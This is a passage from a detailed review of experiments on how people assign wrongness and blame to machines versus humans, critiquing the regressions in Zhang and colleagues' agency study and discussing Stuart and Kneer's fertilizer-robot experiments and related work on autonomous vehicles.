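The researchers found no reliable effect of experience on the weights. All three experience terms change sign between the two versions of the regression. In the ordinary regression, for example, harm counts for more when a machine has high experience (0.089), but with subject fixed effects it counts for less (−0.127). Only the first of these two estimates is significant at the 5 percent level.

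The experiment can't rule out that experience affects how harm and intention combine as much as agency does. With subject fixed effects, the coefficient on E × H × I is 0.314 (standard error 0.178), so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.66. The corresponding coefficient for agency, 0.403, is well inside that range.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agency may have mattered more because every story was about someone or something performing an action. They also think that feelings such as guilt, regret and remorse might affect judgments in the way agency does. This seems worth testing, because the 2007 survey used capacities such as hunger and fear to measure experience, and these have little to do with how an actor feels about having hurt somebody. Embarrassment, probably the closest capacity to guilt in the survey, correlated almost as strongly with agency (0.65)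 as with experience (0.70), so guilt might also correlate with both.

### Limits and uses

The experiment used only British respondents. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results may not apply everywhere, but they expect demographic differences to be smaller than the differences between stories and conditions, as earlier studies found. Respondents also read about machines rather than dealing with them directly, so the results are about how people react to reports of what a machine has done.

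A harder problem is that agency and experience are only one way of describing how people see minds. Another model, which the researchers mention but didn't test, is that people judge others by their warmth and competence. A machine that can plan and control itself probably seems more competent, and in earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review, people saw more autonomous machines as more competent and less warm. The description of high agency might therefore have worked by making people think that Alice was good at the job, and they might then have seen the accident as bad luck rather than the kind of error a poor machine makes. The experiment can't distinguish this from an effect of agency itself.

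Even so, the results could be useful to companies that build machines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could run a similar study to find out how much agency people see in a product and predict how they would judge its mistakes. They also warn that a marketing team could change a machine's description to influence public opinion. Under their equations, a company whose machine had caused a severe accident could reduce the predicted wrongness from 0.578 to 0.413 by presenting the machine as capable of planning and acting for itself, provided that people didn't also start to think it had meant to cause the accident.

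## How far the regression supports the shift

If perceived agency shifts the weight from harm to intention, harm should count for less and intention for more when a machine has more agency. Zhang and colleagues report both changes, but they calculated them from simplified equations that leave out several coefficients of their full regression. Putting those coefficients back hardly affects the result for harm but removes the result for intention. The calculations below aren't in the paper, but they use the coefficients and standard errors in its tables.

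### Harm

In the full regression, going from low to high agency changes the weight of harm by these amounts, where I is perceived intention:

Ordinary least squares: −0.165 + 0.310I

Subject fixed effects: −0.270 + 0.403I

At the median intention rating of 0.2, the weight of harm falls by 0.103 in the first version and by 0.189 in the second. Simplifying the equations made no difference here because the researchers kept both terms. The weight rises instead when the intention rating is above 0.53 in the first version or 0.67 in the second.

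The standard error of the fall shows how likely chance is to produce a fall like this. Brambor, Clark and Golder (2006), in *Understanding Interaction Models*, advise researchers to calculate the standard error of the whole expression rather than look at each coefficient separately. The published tables don't allow an exact calculation, because the errors in the two coefficients may be correlated. If they aren't, the fall is about 2.5 standard errors from zero with ordinary least squares and 2.2 with fixed effects, both above the usual threshold of 1.96. Errors in pairs of coefficients like these are normally negatively correlated, which would make the estimate of the fall more precise.

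### Intention

The corresponding changes in the weight of intention, where H is perceived harm, are:

Ordinary least squares: −0.120 + 0.310H

Subject fixed effects: −0.317 + 0.403H

At the median harm rating of 0.4, the first comes to +0.004, which is practically zero, and the second to −0.156. Zhang and colleagues report a rise of 0.124 (0.310 × 0.4) because they kept only coefficients that were significant in both versions of the regression, which excluded the −0.120.

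But a coefficient that isn't significant may still differ from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval here is about −0.33 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with a large negative value. In the fixed-effects version, the same coefficient is significantly negative. Brambor and colleagues say that a regression with a three-way product such as A × H × I should also contain every two-way product within it, including A × I. They warn that omitting a term biases the other coefficients unless its true coefficient is exactly zero, even if the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers dropped A × I without re-estimating the equation, so the 0.310 they kept is an estimate of what A × H × I adds on top of the −0.120 from A × I.

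With fixed effects, high agency increases the weight of intention only when harm is above about 0.79. If the five possible harm ratings were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, high agency would increase the weight of intention by 0.005 at 0.8 and by 0.086 at 1, and reduce it at the three lower ratings.

The next table gives the weights at the median ratings, with every coefficient kept. The machines are the ones rated low in experience, but agency has the same effect for the others.

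| Actor | Harm (ordinary least squares) | Intention (ordinary least squares) | Harm (fixed effects) | Intention (fixed effects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-agency machine | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.378 | 0.412 |
| High-agency machine | 0.291 | 0.254 | 0.188 | 0.256 |
| Human | 0.249 | 0.462 | 0.227 | 0.479 |

With fixed effects, the weight of intention falls by 0.156 under high agency, moving further from the human value. This fall is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero if the errors are uncorrelated, so it doesn't prove that agency makes people care less about intention. But there is no sign of the predicted increase.

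A weaker version of the claim does fit the table. The ratio of intention's weight to harm's rises in both versions of the regression, from 63 to 87 percent with ordinary least squares and from 109 to 136 percent with fixed effects. It rises because harm loses weight, not because intention gains any.

Keeping every coefficient also changes the result for the failed attempt, where harm is 0 and intention is 1. In the simplified equations, people judged high-agency and low-agency machines equally harshly, at 0.420. In the full ordinary regression, a machine with low experience still scores 0.420 if it has low agency, but only 0.300 if it has high agency. The human score is 0.533, so agency makes the judgment less like that of a human.

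Dropping coefficients also affected the distance between the human and machine equations. With those coefficients dropped, the distance was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones. With every coefficient from the ordinary regression included, the distance depends on experience. For machines with high experience, high agency reduces it from 0.100 to 0.043. For machines with low experience, it is 0.061 with low agency and 0.064 with high agency, so higher agency doesn't bring judgments of these machines closer to judgments of humans. Halfway between the two levels of experience, high agency reduces the distance by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.042.

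### The gap that agency is supposed to close

The view assumes that people weigh harm and intention differently for humans and machines. Zhang and colleagues estimated separate equations for the two but report no test of whether the coefficients differ. Their standard errors allow a rough test. The table gives the human coefficient minus the coefficient for all machines together, divided by the standard error of that difference.

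| Coefficient | Difference (ordinary least squares) | In standard errors | Difference (fixed effects) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.130 | −2.6 | −0.079 | −1.5 |
| Intention | 0.156 | 2.4 | 0.124 | 1.9 |
| Harm × intention | 0.068 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 1.0 |

The differences in harm and intention are significant with ordinary least squares but not with fixed effects, although intention comes close. The difference in the interaction term, which was the main result of the 2021 book by Hidalgo and colleagues, isn't significant with either method. It has the same sign as in the book, and only 118 people judged the human in this experiment, so the sample may have been too small to detect the difference.

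These tests are a little unfair to the researchers, because the coefficient on intention is its weight when harm is zero. At median harm and with fixed effects, intention has 0.156 more weight for humans than for machines, which is probably significant. At median intention, harm has 0.063 less weight for humans, which isn't significant. So in the fixed-effects version, judgments of humans and machines differ mainly in the weight of intention, but agency mainly changes the weight of harm. Agency reduces the weight of harm by three times the gap in that weight between humans and machines, and doesn't narrow the gap in the weight of intention.

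### A missing term for agency

The ordinary regression has no term for agency alone. If people judge a high-agency machine more leniently by the same amount whatever it does, the regression can only represent that leniency as a change in the weights of harm and intention.

Brambor and colleagues illustrate the problem with 500 simulated observations. In their example, X has no effect on Y unless a condition is met, and then each unit of X adds 2 to Y. Meeting the condition also adds 2 to Y regardless of X. Leaving out the term for the condition forces the fitted lines for the two cases to meet where X is 0. With their numbers, the estimated slope would be about −0.5 instead of 0 when the condition is not met, and about 2.5 instead of 2 when it is. The mistake is common. Of 156 political science articles that used interaction terms, only 16 included all the necessary terms, interpreted them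 correctly and calculated meaningful effects with standard errors.

The same thing could have happened with Alice. Suppose people are more lenient towards the high-agency machine by 0.11 in every story and give harm the same weight for both machines. If harm is the only other factor and its ratings are evenly spread from 0 to 1, leaving out the agency term produces a coefficient of about −0.165 on A × H, which matches the published figure.

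Subject fixed effects solve this problem. Each respondent read about only one machine, so the respondent's own constant absorbs any general leniency towards it. The coefficient on A × H is even more negative with fixed effects (−0.270), so the missing term can't explain why harm loses weight. Absorbing that leniency is also a good reason to trust the fixed-effects version more, but the result for intention looks worst in that version.

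*Interactions in Fixed Effects Regression Models* (Giesselmann and Schmidt-Catran, 2022) shows that the usual fixed-effects method doesn't fully remove differences between people from an interaction of two variables that both vary within a person. Harm and intention both vary from story to story, so the term A × H × I may partly compare respondents who see a lot of harm everywhere with respondents who see little, instead of comparing each respondent's judgments of more and less harmful acts. The terms A × H and A × I don't have this problem, because a respondent's A is the same for all nine stories.

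### Nine answers from each person

The 4,563 sets of machine ratings came from 507 people who each judged nine stories. Someone who cares unusually little about harm will probably show it in all nine answers, so those answers contain less information than nine answers from different people would. Researchers usually deal with this by *clustering* the standard errors, which means calculating them in a way that allows one person's answers to be related.

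*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that clustering is an experimental design issue when assignment is correlated within groups. Here assignment is perfectly correlated within each participant, because each participant judged a single machine nine times. Zhang and colleagues don't mention clustering. Subject fixed effects don't replace clustering, because they allow people to differ in overall severity but not in how much weight they give to harm.

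Without the raw data, nobody can say how much larger the clustered errors would be. The coefficient on A × H would stop being significant if its standard error were 2.6 times as large with ordinary least squares, or 1.7 times as large with fixed effects. For A × H × I, the standard error would need to be only 1.2 times as large with ordinary least squares, or 1.31 times as large with fixed effects. Under their own rule, the researchers would then have had to drop A × H × I, and the simplified equations would have shown no effect of agency on the weight of intention.

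### Nine stories

The stories are also a small sample of the things a machine might do wrong. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticizes psychologists for rarely accounting for this kind of sampling. If they don't, their results apply to new people but only to the same materials, as Wolsiefer explains for tests of implicit attitudes.

This matters because one story can strongly affect the weights. In the story of the falling tree, harm is high and intention is low. If people think that a high-agency Alice is a good driver who had bad luck, they may be more lenient in this story alone. The regression will then show a lower weight for harm, even if people weigh harm as before in the other eight stories.

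Zhang and colleagues didn't use scenario fixed effects, which would give each story its own constant. Hidalgo and colleagues used them in the 2021 book when they studied respondents' gender, education and ethnicity, but not in the moral functions. With fixed effects, the weights would reflect comparisons between people who saw more harm in a given story and people who saw less, rather than comparisons between different stories, such as plagiarism and a car crash. The regression still wouldn't show whether agency worked differently in different stories unless each story also had its own agency term.

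The five-point scale may also have affected the interaction. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that regressions can produce false interactions when their assumptions about the outcome scale are wrong. In the full ordinary regression with low experience, a severe accident scores 0.578 for a low-agency machine and 0.413 for a high-agency one. Full intention adds 0.292 for the low-agency machine and 0.482 for the high-agency one, but the low-agency machine's score had less room to rise. As a share of the remaining room on the scale, the increases are closer, at 69 percent for the low-agency machine and 82 percent for the high-agency one.

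### What "agency" measures

The paper doesn't make clear whether A in the regression is the description a respondent read or the respondent's own rating of Alice's capacities. The simplified equations set A to 1 for high agency and 0 for low agency, which suggests the description. However, the paper calls A "perceived agency", which could mean the ratings respondents gave before reading the stories.

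The standard errors suggest that A is the ratings themselves rather than a división of respondents into two groups. If A divided the respondents into two equal groups, the standard errors of the agency terms should be about twice those in the regression for all machines together. With fixed effects, they would be about 0.040 for A × H, 0.068 for A × I and 0.082 for A × H × I. The published figures are about twice as large, at 0.080, 0.132 and 0.157. Ratings could easily produce errors of this size, because they are less spread out than zeros and ones, and because people who see more agency in a machine also tend to see more experience in it.

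If A is a rating, the experiment loses some of the protection of random assignment. The experiment randomly assigned which description people read, but not how much agency they saw in it, so differences in politics, for example, could again affect the comparison.

The equations for high and low agency would also describe ratings of Alice's agency at the top and bottom of the scale, not typical reactions to the two descriptions. If the description raised agency ratings by half the scale, it would reduce the weight of harm by only half as much as the equations imply, or about 0.05 at the median with ordinary least squares.

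Zhang and colleagues used ratings of three capacities to represent agency: self-restraint, telling right from wrong and remembering things. The ratings did not cover planning, which is central to their definition of agency. People may also think that an actor that can tell right from wrong should be judged by its intentions, whether or not they think it can plan.

Another problem is how the stories describe Alice. She has a woman's name and is called "she" in all five conditions. A record label hires her to write lyrics, and a family employs her as a cleaner. As a police officer, she is unsure whether a man is a known terrorist. She sounds like a person even when the introduction has said that she is a machine with little agency. This description probably made the low-agency machine seem more capable than intended, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of agency. It might also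 explain why the differences between humans and machines were mostly smaller than in the 2021 book. The results may not apply to machines that people call "it".

### Ratings that depend on the description

The regression compares machines at the same levels of perceived harm and intention, but the description of Alice can also change the harm and intention ratings. The diagram below shows why that matters for intention. Each arrow goes from a cause to an effect.

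```
Description  →  Intention rating  ←  Distrust of machines
        ↘               ↓               ↙
                 Wrongness rating
```

Random assignment ensures that people who distrust machines are equally common among readers of each description, but not among readers who gave the same intention rating. If high agency and distrust both raise the rating, then among people who gave the same rating, those who read about a low-agency machine are probably more distrustful than those who read about a high-agency one. Comparing them mixes the effect of the description with the effect of distrust. Statisticians call the intention rating a *collider* because the arrows from agency and distrust meet there in a causal diagram. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) gives a similar example from community policing, where the communities that carry out a programme properly may already differ from the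 rest in ways that affect crime.

The weights can also be wrong. Suppose that nobody bases judgments of wrongness on intention, but distrustful people rate whatever a machine does as 0.1 more wrong than other people do. They also rate its actions as more intentional, by 0.2 for a machine that can't plan and by 0.4 for one that can, because they suspect the second machine of plotting something. A regression across all these people gives intention a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the low-agency machine and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for the high-agency machine.

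Subject fixed effects would remove this error, since the distrust affects all of a person's answers equally, but they can't remove a reaction to a single story. For example, someone who was once hit by a van may give the falling-tree story higher ratings for harm, intention and wrongness alike. Judgments of wrongness could also affect judgments of intention, if people call an act intentional because they have already condemned it.

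Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how large such errors can be. They asked about 1,200 people whether they would vote to keep a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, in office. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which reduced support by 0.214 on a four-point scale. When the researchers then divided people by how close they felt to Eid's politics, the endorsement seemed to *raise* support by 0.257 among those who felt close to her and reduce it by 0.460 among the others.

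The first of these groups is misleading because the endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it, and probably liked Trump more. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that a regression with an interaction term is valid only if the experiment doesn't change the interacting variable. They found that 35 of 75 experiments in leading political science journals used a variable or dropped respondents in a way that could cause this kind of bias.

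Zhang and colleagues dropped 94 of their 719 participants for failing an attention check or giving the same answer to every question. The attention check was a story about Alice, in which she approves an untested material and a bridge collapses, so whether Alice was described as a human or a machine could have affected who passed. There is no obvious sign that it did, since 118 people remained for the human Alice and an average of 127 for each machine, a difference that random assignment could easily produce.

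Holding a rating constant isn't always a mistake. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) separates the bias that comes from blocking a route between cause and effect from all other bias. Zhang and colleagues want to block one such route, since an act that seems worse only because it looks more intentional is no evidence that the weights have changed. But the same step also lets distrust and other hidden causes bias the estimate. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against such adjustments in nearly all cases.

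Asking for the harm and intention ratings before telling people who the actor was can change how they respond to what follows, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. They show that, with either order, researchers cannot tell even whether an interaction is positive or negative without further assumptions, such as that the questions can push answers in only one direction. It is simpler to vary the intention and the outcome in the story itself, as Cushman did with Jenny and the hot metal.

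### A descriptive reading

Zhang and colleagues could reply that they only meant to describe how people judge machines. Hidalgo and colleagues, whose method they adopted, call their own picture of harm, intention and wrongness "purely descriptive". Rohrer and Arslan (2021) explain that how researchers may interpret an interaction depends on whether the data identify it as causal.

The regression can be read as a summary of how ratings of harm, intention and wrongness go together in each group of respondents. If A records which description people read, any difference in this pattern between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the description, because nothing else differed systematically between them. This is true even if harm and intention ratings don't cause judgments of wrongness. Such a difference would show that describing Alice as more capable changes how harm ratings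 relate to wrongness ratings, but not that any individual respondent gave harm less weight.

This is a good defence of the result for harm, which has the predicted sign in both versions of the regression and would remain significant even if the standard errors were a fair amount larger. The defence is weaker if A is a rating, but the researchers could easily check the result by rerunning the regression with the assigned descriptions, a separate term for agency and clustered errors. The defence doesn't help with intention because, even as a description of the ratings, the full regression shows no increase in the weight of intention at the median level of harm.

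## The view that machines and people are judged by the same mental-state standard

People may judge machines and humans by the same standard, based mostly on what the actor knew or meant. The two previous views assume instead that people weigh harm and intention differently when the actor is a machine. Under a shared standard, a robot that knowingly risks poisoning people would seem about as wrong as a person who does the same, and a robot unaware of the risk would be excused as much as an unaware person. People might still judge a machine differently from a human, but only because they attribute different mental states to it.

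The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Stuart and Kneer varied the actor's knowledge and the outcome in the story, so they did not have to rely on participants' own ratings of harm and intention.

### Jarvis and the fertilizer

In the story, a farming company called Shill & Co. entrusts its potato fields to Jarvis, who uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people become seriously ill, while in others rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers.

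The researchers recruited 614 Americans and kept 513, each of whom read one of the 12 versions. They rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to. In a preprint of the paper, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most and the robot least, because people would doubt that a robot really knew what it was doing.

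The results use a measure called *partial eta squared*. It compares the variation in ratings that a factor produces with the variation left over among people who read the same version:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + leftover variation)

The calculation leaves out variation due to the other factors, so the values for different factors needn't add up to 1. The table shows the main values, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

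| Source of variation | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.189* | 0.219* |
| Outcome | 0.018* | 0.002 |
| Actor | 0.001 | 0.038* |
| Actor × knowledge | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Actor × outcome | 0.025* | 0.040* |

Like the shares in Cushman's experiments, these numbers exaggerate the contrast between large and small effects. Jarvis's knowledge changed wrongness ratings by about 0.97 standard deviations and the outcome changed them by about 0.27, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings among people who read the same version. Knowledge therefore had between three and four times as much effect as the outcome. The ratio of belief to outcome was similar when Cushman's respondents judged Jenny.

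If people judged robots mainly by outcomes, knowledge should have affected judgments of the robot less than judgments of the human. The interaction between actor and knowledge tests this, and for wrongness it was tiny (p = 0.575). The result is good evidence that knowledge matters for robots, but weaker evidence that it matters exactly as much as for humans. With about 170 people per actor, the comparison between the robot and the human has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so knowledge could easily matter a little less for robots without the experiment detecting it.

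The interaction between actor and outcome, which was significant for wrongness, is harder to dismiss. Stuart and Kneer give it little attention because its partial eta squared, 0.025, is so small, but this measure makes interactions look smaller than they are. If only the robot differed from the other two actors, 0.025 would mean that harm changed wrongness ratings for the robot by about two thirds of a standard deviation more, or less, than it changed ratings for the others. Stuart and Kneer don't discuss whether the change was larger or smaller for the robot. If it was larger, the result would partly support the view that people judge machines by their outcomes.

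### Whether people mean that a robot knows

People agreed about equally that the human, the company and the robot knew about the pollution when the story said so. They might have been speaking loosely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating something as having beliefs and desires because this is the easiest way to predict what it will do. For example, someone may say that a self-driving car with its indicator on "wants" to change lanes, without thinking that it wants anything.

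Stuart and Kneer suspected that people start with this shorthand and slide from it into moral judgment. On the moderate version of their "Slippery Slope" hypothesis, people would take back their claims about the robot's mind if they stopped to think. On the strong version, people mean those claims literally. Stuart and Kneer showed the story again and asked how far people agreed that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If people had been speaking loosely, they should have become reluctant to say that the robot knew, without quotation marks, and preferred "had information". They didn't, and the pattern of answers was similar for all three actors (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer took this as support for the strong version.

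The test would have identified people who were uncomfortable with "knew", but it can't show much about what the others meant by the word. Among the 181 people who read about the robot, answers about knowing with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97, so most people probably ignored the quotation marks. People can also say that a robot knows something without believing that it has a mind. Stuart and Kneer mention that when another researcher asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 percent said no.

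People who thought the robot knew more still tended to judge it more harshly. Among those who read about the robot, perceived knowledge correlated at 0.53 with wrongness and 0.57 with blame. In the whole sample, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.63. These correlations can't show which judgment came first, but the experimenters also varied knowledge directly, and this changed judgments of both wrongness and blame.

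### Less blame after harm

Blame also depended mainly on knowledge. When people fell ill, respondents blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than they blamed a robot that had done the same thing in a rainy season and hurt nobody, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*. Harm increased blame, as it usually does, for a human or a company that didn't know about the pollution.

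The comparison between the harmful and the lucky robot was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and just short of significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Different people read these versions, so the results can be combined, giving a p-value of about 0.008. That is fairly strong for a single experiment, but nobody had predicted the effect, and it comes from one story about one kind of harm.

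In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), the same researchers gave a similar story to 347 people, who judged only robots. Jarvis was aware of a 20 percent risk that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The outcome had no significant effect on blame for the robot (p = 0.418). Any true effect was probably smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 in the first experiment. The inverse outcome effect may therefore be weaker than it first appeared, or depend on details of the story.

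Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation for the effect, if it is real, is that people are trying to avoid a *responsibility gap*, where somebody has suffered harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. On this account, respondents hold back from blaming the robot when people fall ill because doing so would get in the way of holding a human responsible. They can blame the robot freely when nobody falls ill, since there is little to answer for.

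The preprint contains two more explanations. Blame may be a way of teaching someone to behave better. People would then try to teach the robot when its action happens to cause no harm, but after real harm they would look for the human whose behaviour needs to change. Or people may want to make an example of someone. Unplugging a guilty robot wouldn't frighten other robots, so they would look for a human instead. Stuart and Kneer noted that this second explanation doesn't explain why people blame the robot so much when nobody is hurt.

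If people look for a responsible human after harm, they should also judge the company that used the robot more harshly. In Kneer and Stuart's second experiment, the outcome had a small effect on how wrong people thought it was for Shill & Co. to have Jarvis manage the fields (p = 0.029), and its effect on blame for the company narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Harm probably raised these ratings, which would mean people did judge the company more harshly, but they didn't clearly excuse the robot.

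The inverse outcome effect might even be an instance of the mental-state standard. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people blame a harmful robot less because they think it knew less. When the robot knew about the pollution, respondents attributed less knowledge to it than to the human if people fell ill (p = 0.027), but about the same amount if nobody did. This can't be the whole explanation, because blame for the robot also seemed to fall after harm when the story said it knew nothing, which left people hardly any knowledge to deny.

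A bad outcome doesn't always protect a robot from blame either. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) found that when a story described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, although they didn't see its action as more intentional. This result and Stuart and Kneer's could both be right, because this study compared harm with benefit, while theirs compared harm with harm avoided by luck.

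If the effect proved reliable, companies could find it harder to deflect blame onto a robot after a serious accident. Robots that learn from what people say to them might also learn to take more risks if they received less blame after causing harm.

### Knowing and intending

Stuart and Kneer varied what Jarvis knew but not what he wanted. They thought it would usually make little sense for someone to knowingly do something while hoping it wouldn't happen. But someone can know about a risk without wanting the harm, like the driver who speeds down a crowded street because he is late. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, respondents on average disagreed that he wanted it. The experiment therefore tested judgments of something close to recklessness, and its results may not apply to deliberate attacks.

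Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, varied intention directly. Their 2,647 participants read about a taxi driver or a self-driving car that hits another car at a busy intersection and injures the person in it. They rated blame from 0 to 100, then received five pieces of evidence, one at a time, and rated it again. The evidence covered whether the driver or self-driving car caused the crash intentionally, wanted it, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it and tried to prevent it. The researchers chose yes or no at random for each.

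Before people had any evidence, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 versus 59.8). The difference disappeared once they had all the evidence. This is consistent with people judging machines and humans by the same standard, but making different assumptions about them when information is missing.

But evidence that the crash was intentional raised blame by 11.9 points for the human and only 5.8 points for the self-driving car. This difference probably isn't due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Stojilović and colleagues report no such difference for the other evidence. Foreseeability, the closest of the five to what Jarvis knew, seems to have affected blame for both in much the same way.

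This doesn't contradict the fertilizer experiment. The difference of about 6 points is 0.2 standard deviations of the final blame ratings, and Stuart and Kneer's margin of error was about twice that. They could easily have missed a difference of this size even if they had varied intention instead of knowledge.

The averages for individual versions also suggest that evidence affects judgments of humans more than judgments of machines. Depending on the evidence, average blame ranged from 42.8 to 91.5 for the taxi driver, but only from 51.6 to 84.2 for the self-driving car. Each of these extreme averages comes from only about 40 to 50 people, so some of the spread is chance. Some combinations of evidence were also odd. In the version with the most blame, the driver crashed on purpose but nobody could have foreseen the crash, and participants seem to have ignored the second claim.

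A defender of the mental-state standard could say that participants didn't believe a car had crashed on purpose. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, asked people to explain their judgments of real-world wrongs in their own words. People denied agency to AIs more often than to humans, and described the AIs as programmed and so not intending what happened. They saw the humans as highly intentional, and either held them fully responsible or excused their actions as mistakes.

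The smaller effect on blame for the car could therefore mean that people saw less intention in the car or that they gave its intention less weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though asking participants afterwards how intentional they thought the crash was would help. The experiment also can't show how much harm counts, because every version ends with the same person injured.

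The same uncertainty affects other experiments on AI intentions. In the first study of *Attributions of intent and moral responsibility to AI agents*, Ayad and Plaks (2025) varied how intentional an AI was, along with its social and psychological features. In the data description of the same title, Ayad (2024) writes that people seemed to judge an AI more leniently when it was part of a human social network. Three follow-up studies examined whether this was because of how much free will people saw in the AI, or how distinct they thought its mind was from its programmers' minds.

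The second explanation has no real equivalent when people judge an ordinary adult. If respondents think an AI's intentions really belong to its programmers, they may take those intentions seriously without blaming the AI for them.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Stuart and Kneer found that judgments of wrongness and blame both depended heavily on knowledge. However, the two judgments correlated at 0.70 in the whole sample but only at 0.52 among people who read about the robot. Some people apparently thought the robot had done something wrong without thinking it deserved much blame.

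Voiklis, Kim and colleagues (2016) offer one reason for this view in *Moral judgments of human vs. robot agents*. They analysed how people justified their judgments of humans and robots in moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person or let several die. Stuart and Kneer report that people gave the same kinds of reasons for both. People justified judgments of wrongness by mentioning consequences and prohibitions, and judgments of blame by mentioning the actor's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose.

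This supports a common standard, but the standard for wrongness doesn't seem to be based on mental states. The result also seems to reverse the usual pattern for humans, in which outcomes matter more for blame than for wrongness. The dilemmas probably explain much of this, because the actor knows in advance what each choice will lead to. Knowledge therefore can't make one choice seem worse than another, and people have to cite the consequences or a rule. People's stated reasons may also differ from what affects their judgments, so an experiment that changes only what the actor knows is better evidence about the effect of knowledge.

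Merz and Terrucha's preliminary results, in which punishment depended mainly on outcomes, look like a more direct challenge. They used a game that Cushman and colleagues introduced in 2009. In the original game, one player divides $10 with another by choosing which of three dice to roll. One die usually gives a selfish division, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but each can produce all three results. The choice of die therefore indicates the player's intention, and the roll determines the outcome. The other player can then punish or reward the first.

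Cushman and colleagues found that punishments and rewards depended more on the roll than on the choice of die, even when both players were human. So when people in the same game punish an AI mainly for the outcome, they may be treating it as they would treat a person. But Merz and Terrucha found a marginal effect of intentions for human decision-makers, which suggests that intention counts for slightly more when the actor is human.

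Another group of studies supports a common standard but does not show that the standard is about mental states. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people on cases where two actors contributed to a harmful outcome on the road, in medicine or in a military operation. People blamed an actor who had broken a norm more than one who had followed it, and in the first two studies this difference was similar for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one actor, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the machine.

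Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. But a driver can break a rule unknowingly, and a machine can break one because of a fault. People who assign blame for broken rules may therefore be using a standard in which what the actor knew or wanted matters little.

Other experiments have found that blame depends on whether the actor is a machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mentions one by Awad and colleagues in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. It also mentions one by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

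People may also disagree about what a machine caused before they consider what it knew. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants thought a human had contributed more to the outcome than an AI, even when both had performed the same action. If people think a human caused more of the harm, they could blame the human more while giving both actors' mental states the same weight.

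### What kind of robot people had in mind

Stuart and Kneer might have found a common standard because of the robot they described. The main text of their paper says the robot "can make its own decisions". The version printed with the materials makes it sound more human, describing a robot "who can take his own decisions", and the survey questions also called it "he". They did not test a robot that merely followed instructions. The robot they described sounds a lot like the high-agency machine of Zhang and colleagues, which people judged more as they judged a human.

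In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer worried that respondents might have imagined "anthropomorphic, super futuristic AIs", and suggested repeating the experiment with a simpler, box-like AI. If Zhang and colleagues are right, people would care less about what such a machine knew and more about whether anyone got hurt. Both groups could then be right about the machines they studied.

Kneer and Stuart made part of the missing comparison in their second experiment by describing the robot at three levels of sophistication. The least sophisticated robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health", and couldn't form ideas about what people think. The middle one had all of these concepts and could form such ideas, and the most sophisticated also had something like emotions. All three were aware of the 20 percent risk.

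Respondents were much less willing to say that the least sophisticated robot *knew* it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. The partial eta squared for sophistication was 0.347 for knowledge of the risk and 0.131 for blame. But they judged its action about as wrong as the other two robots' actions (p = 0.622). Kneer and Stuart found this curious, and it is hard to reconcile with the mental-state standard. In the fertilizer experiment, people judged the action less wrong when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, so they should also have judged it less wrong when they doubted that the robot understood the risk.

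The difference may come from the stories. In the first, readers were told outright that Jarvis did not know. In the second, every robot had the information, and people doubted only whether the simplest one understood it. The question was also different. It asked whether it was wrong for Jarvis to use the fertilizer, and some respondents may have answered that nobody should have used it. This reading would fit Voiklis and colleagues' finding that people justify judgments of wrongness by rules and consequences. It would also fit the idea that knowledge counts for less when a machine has little agency, since people could then doubt that the robot knew without judging its action less harshly.

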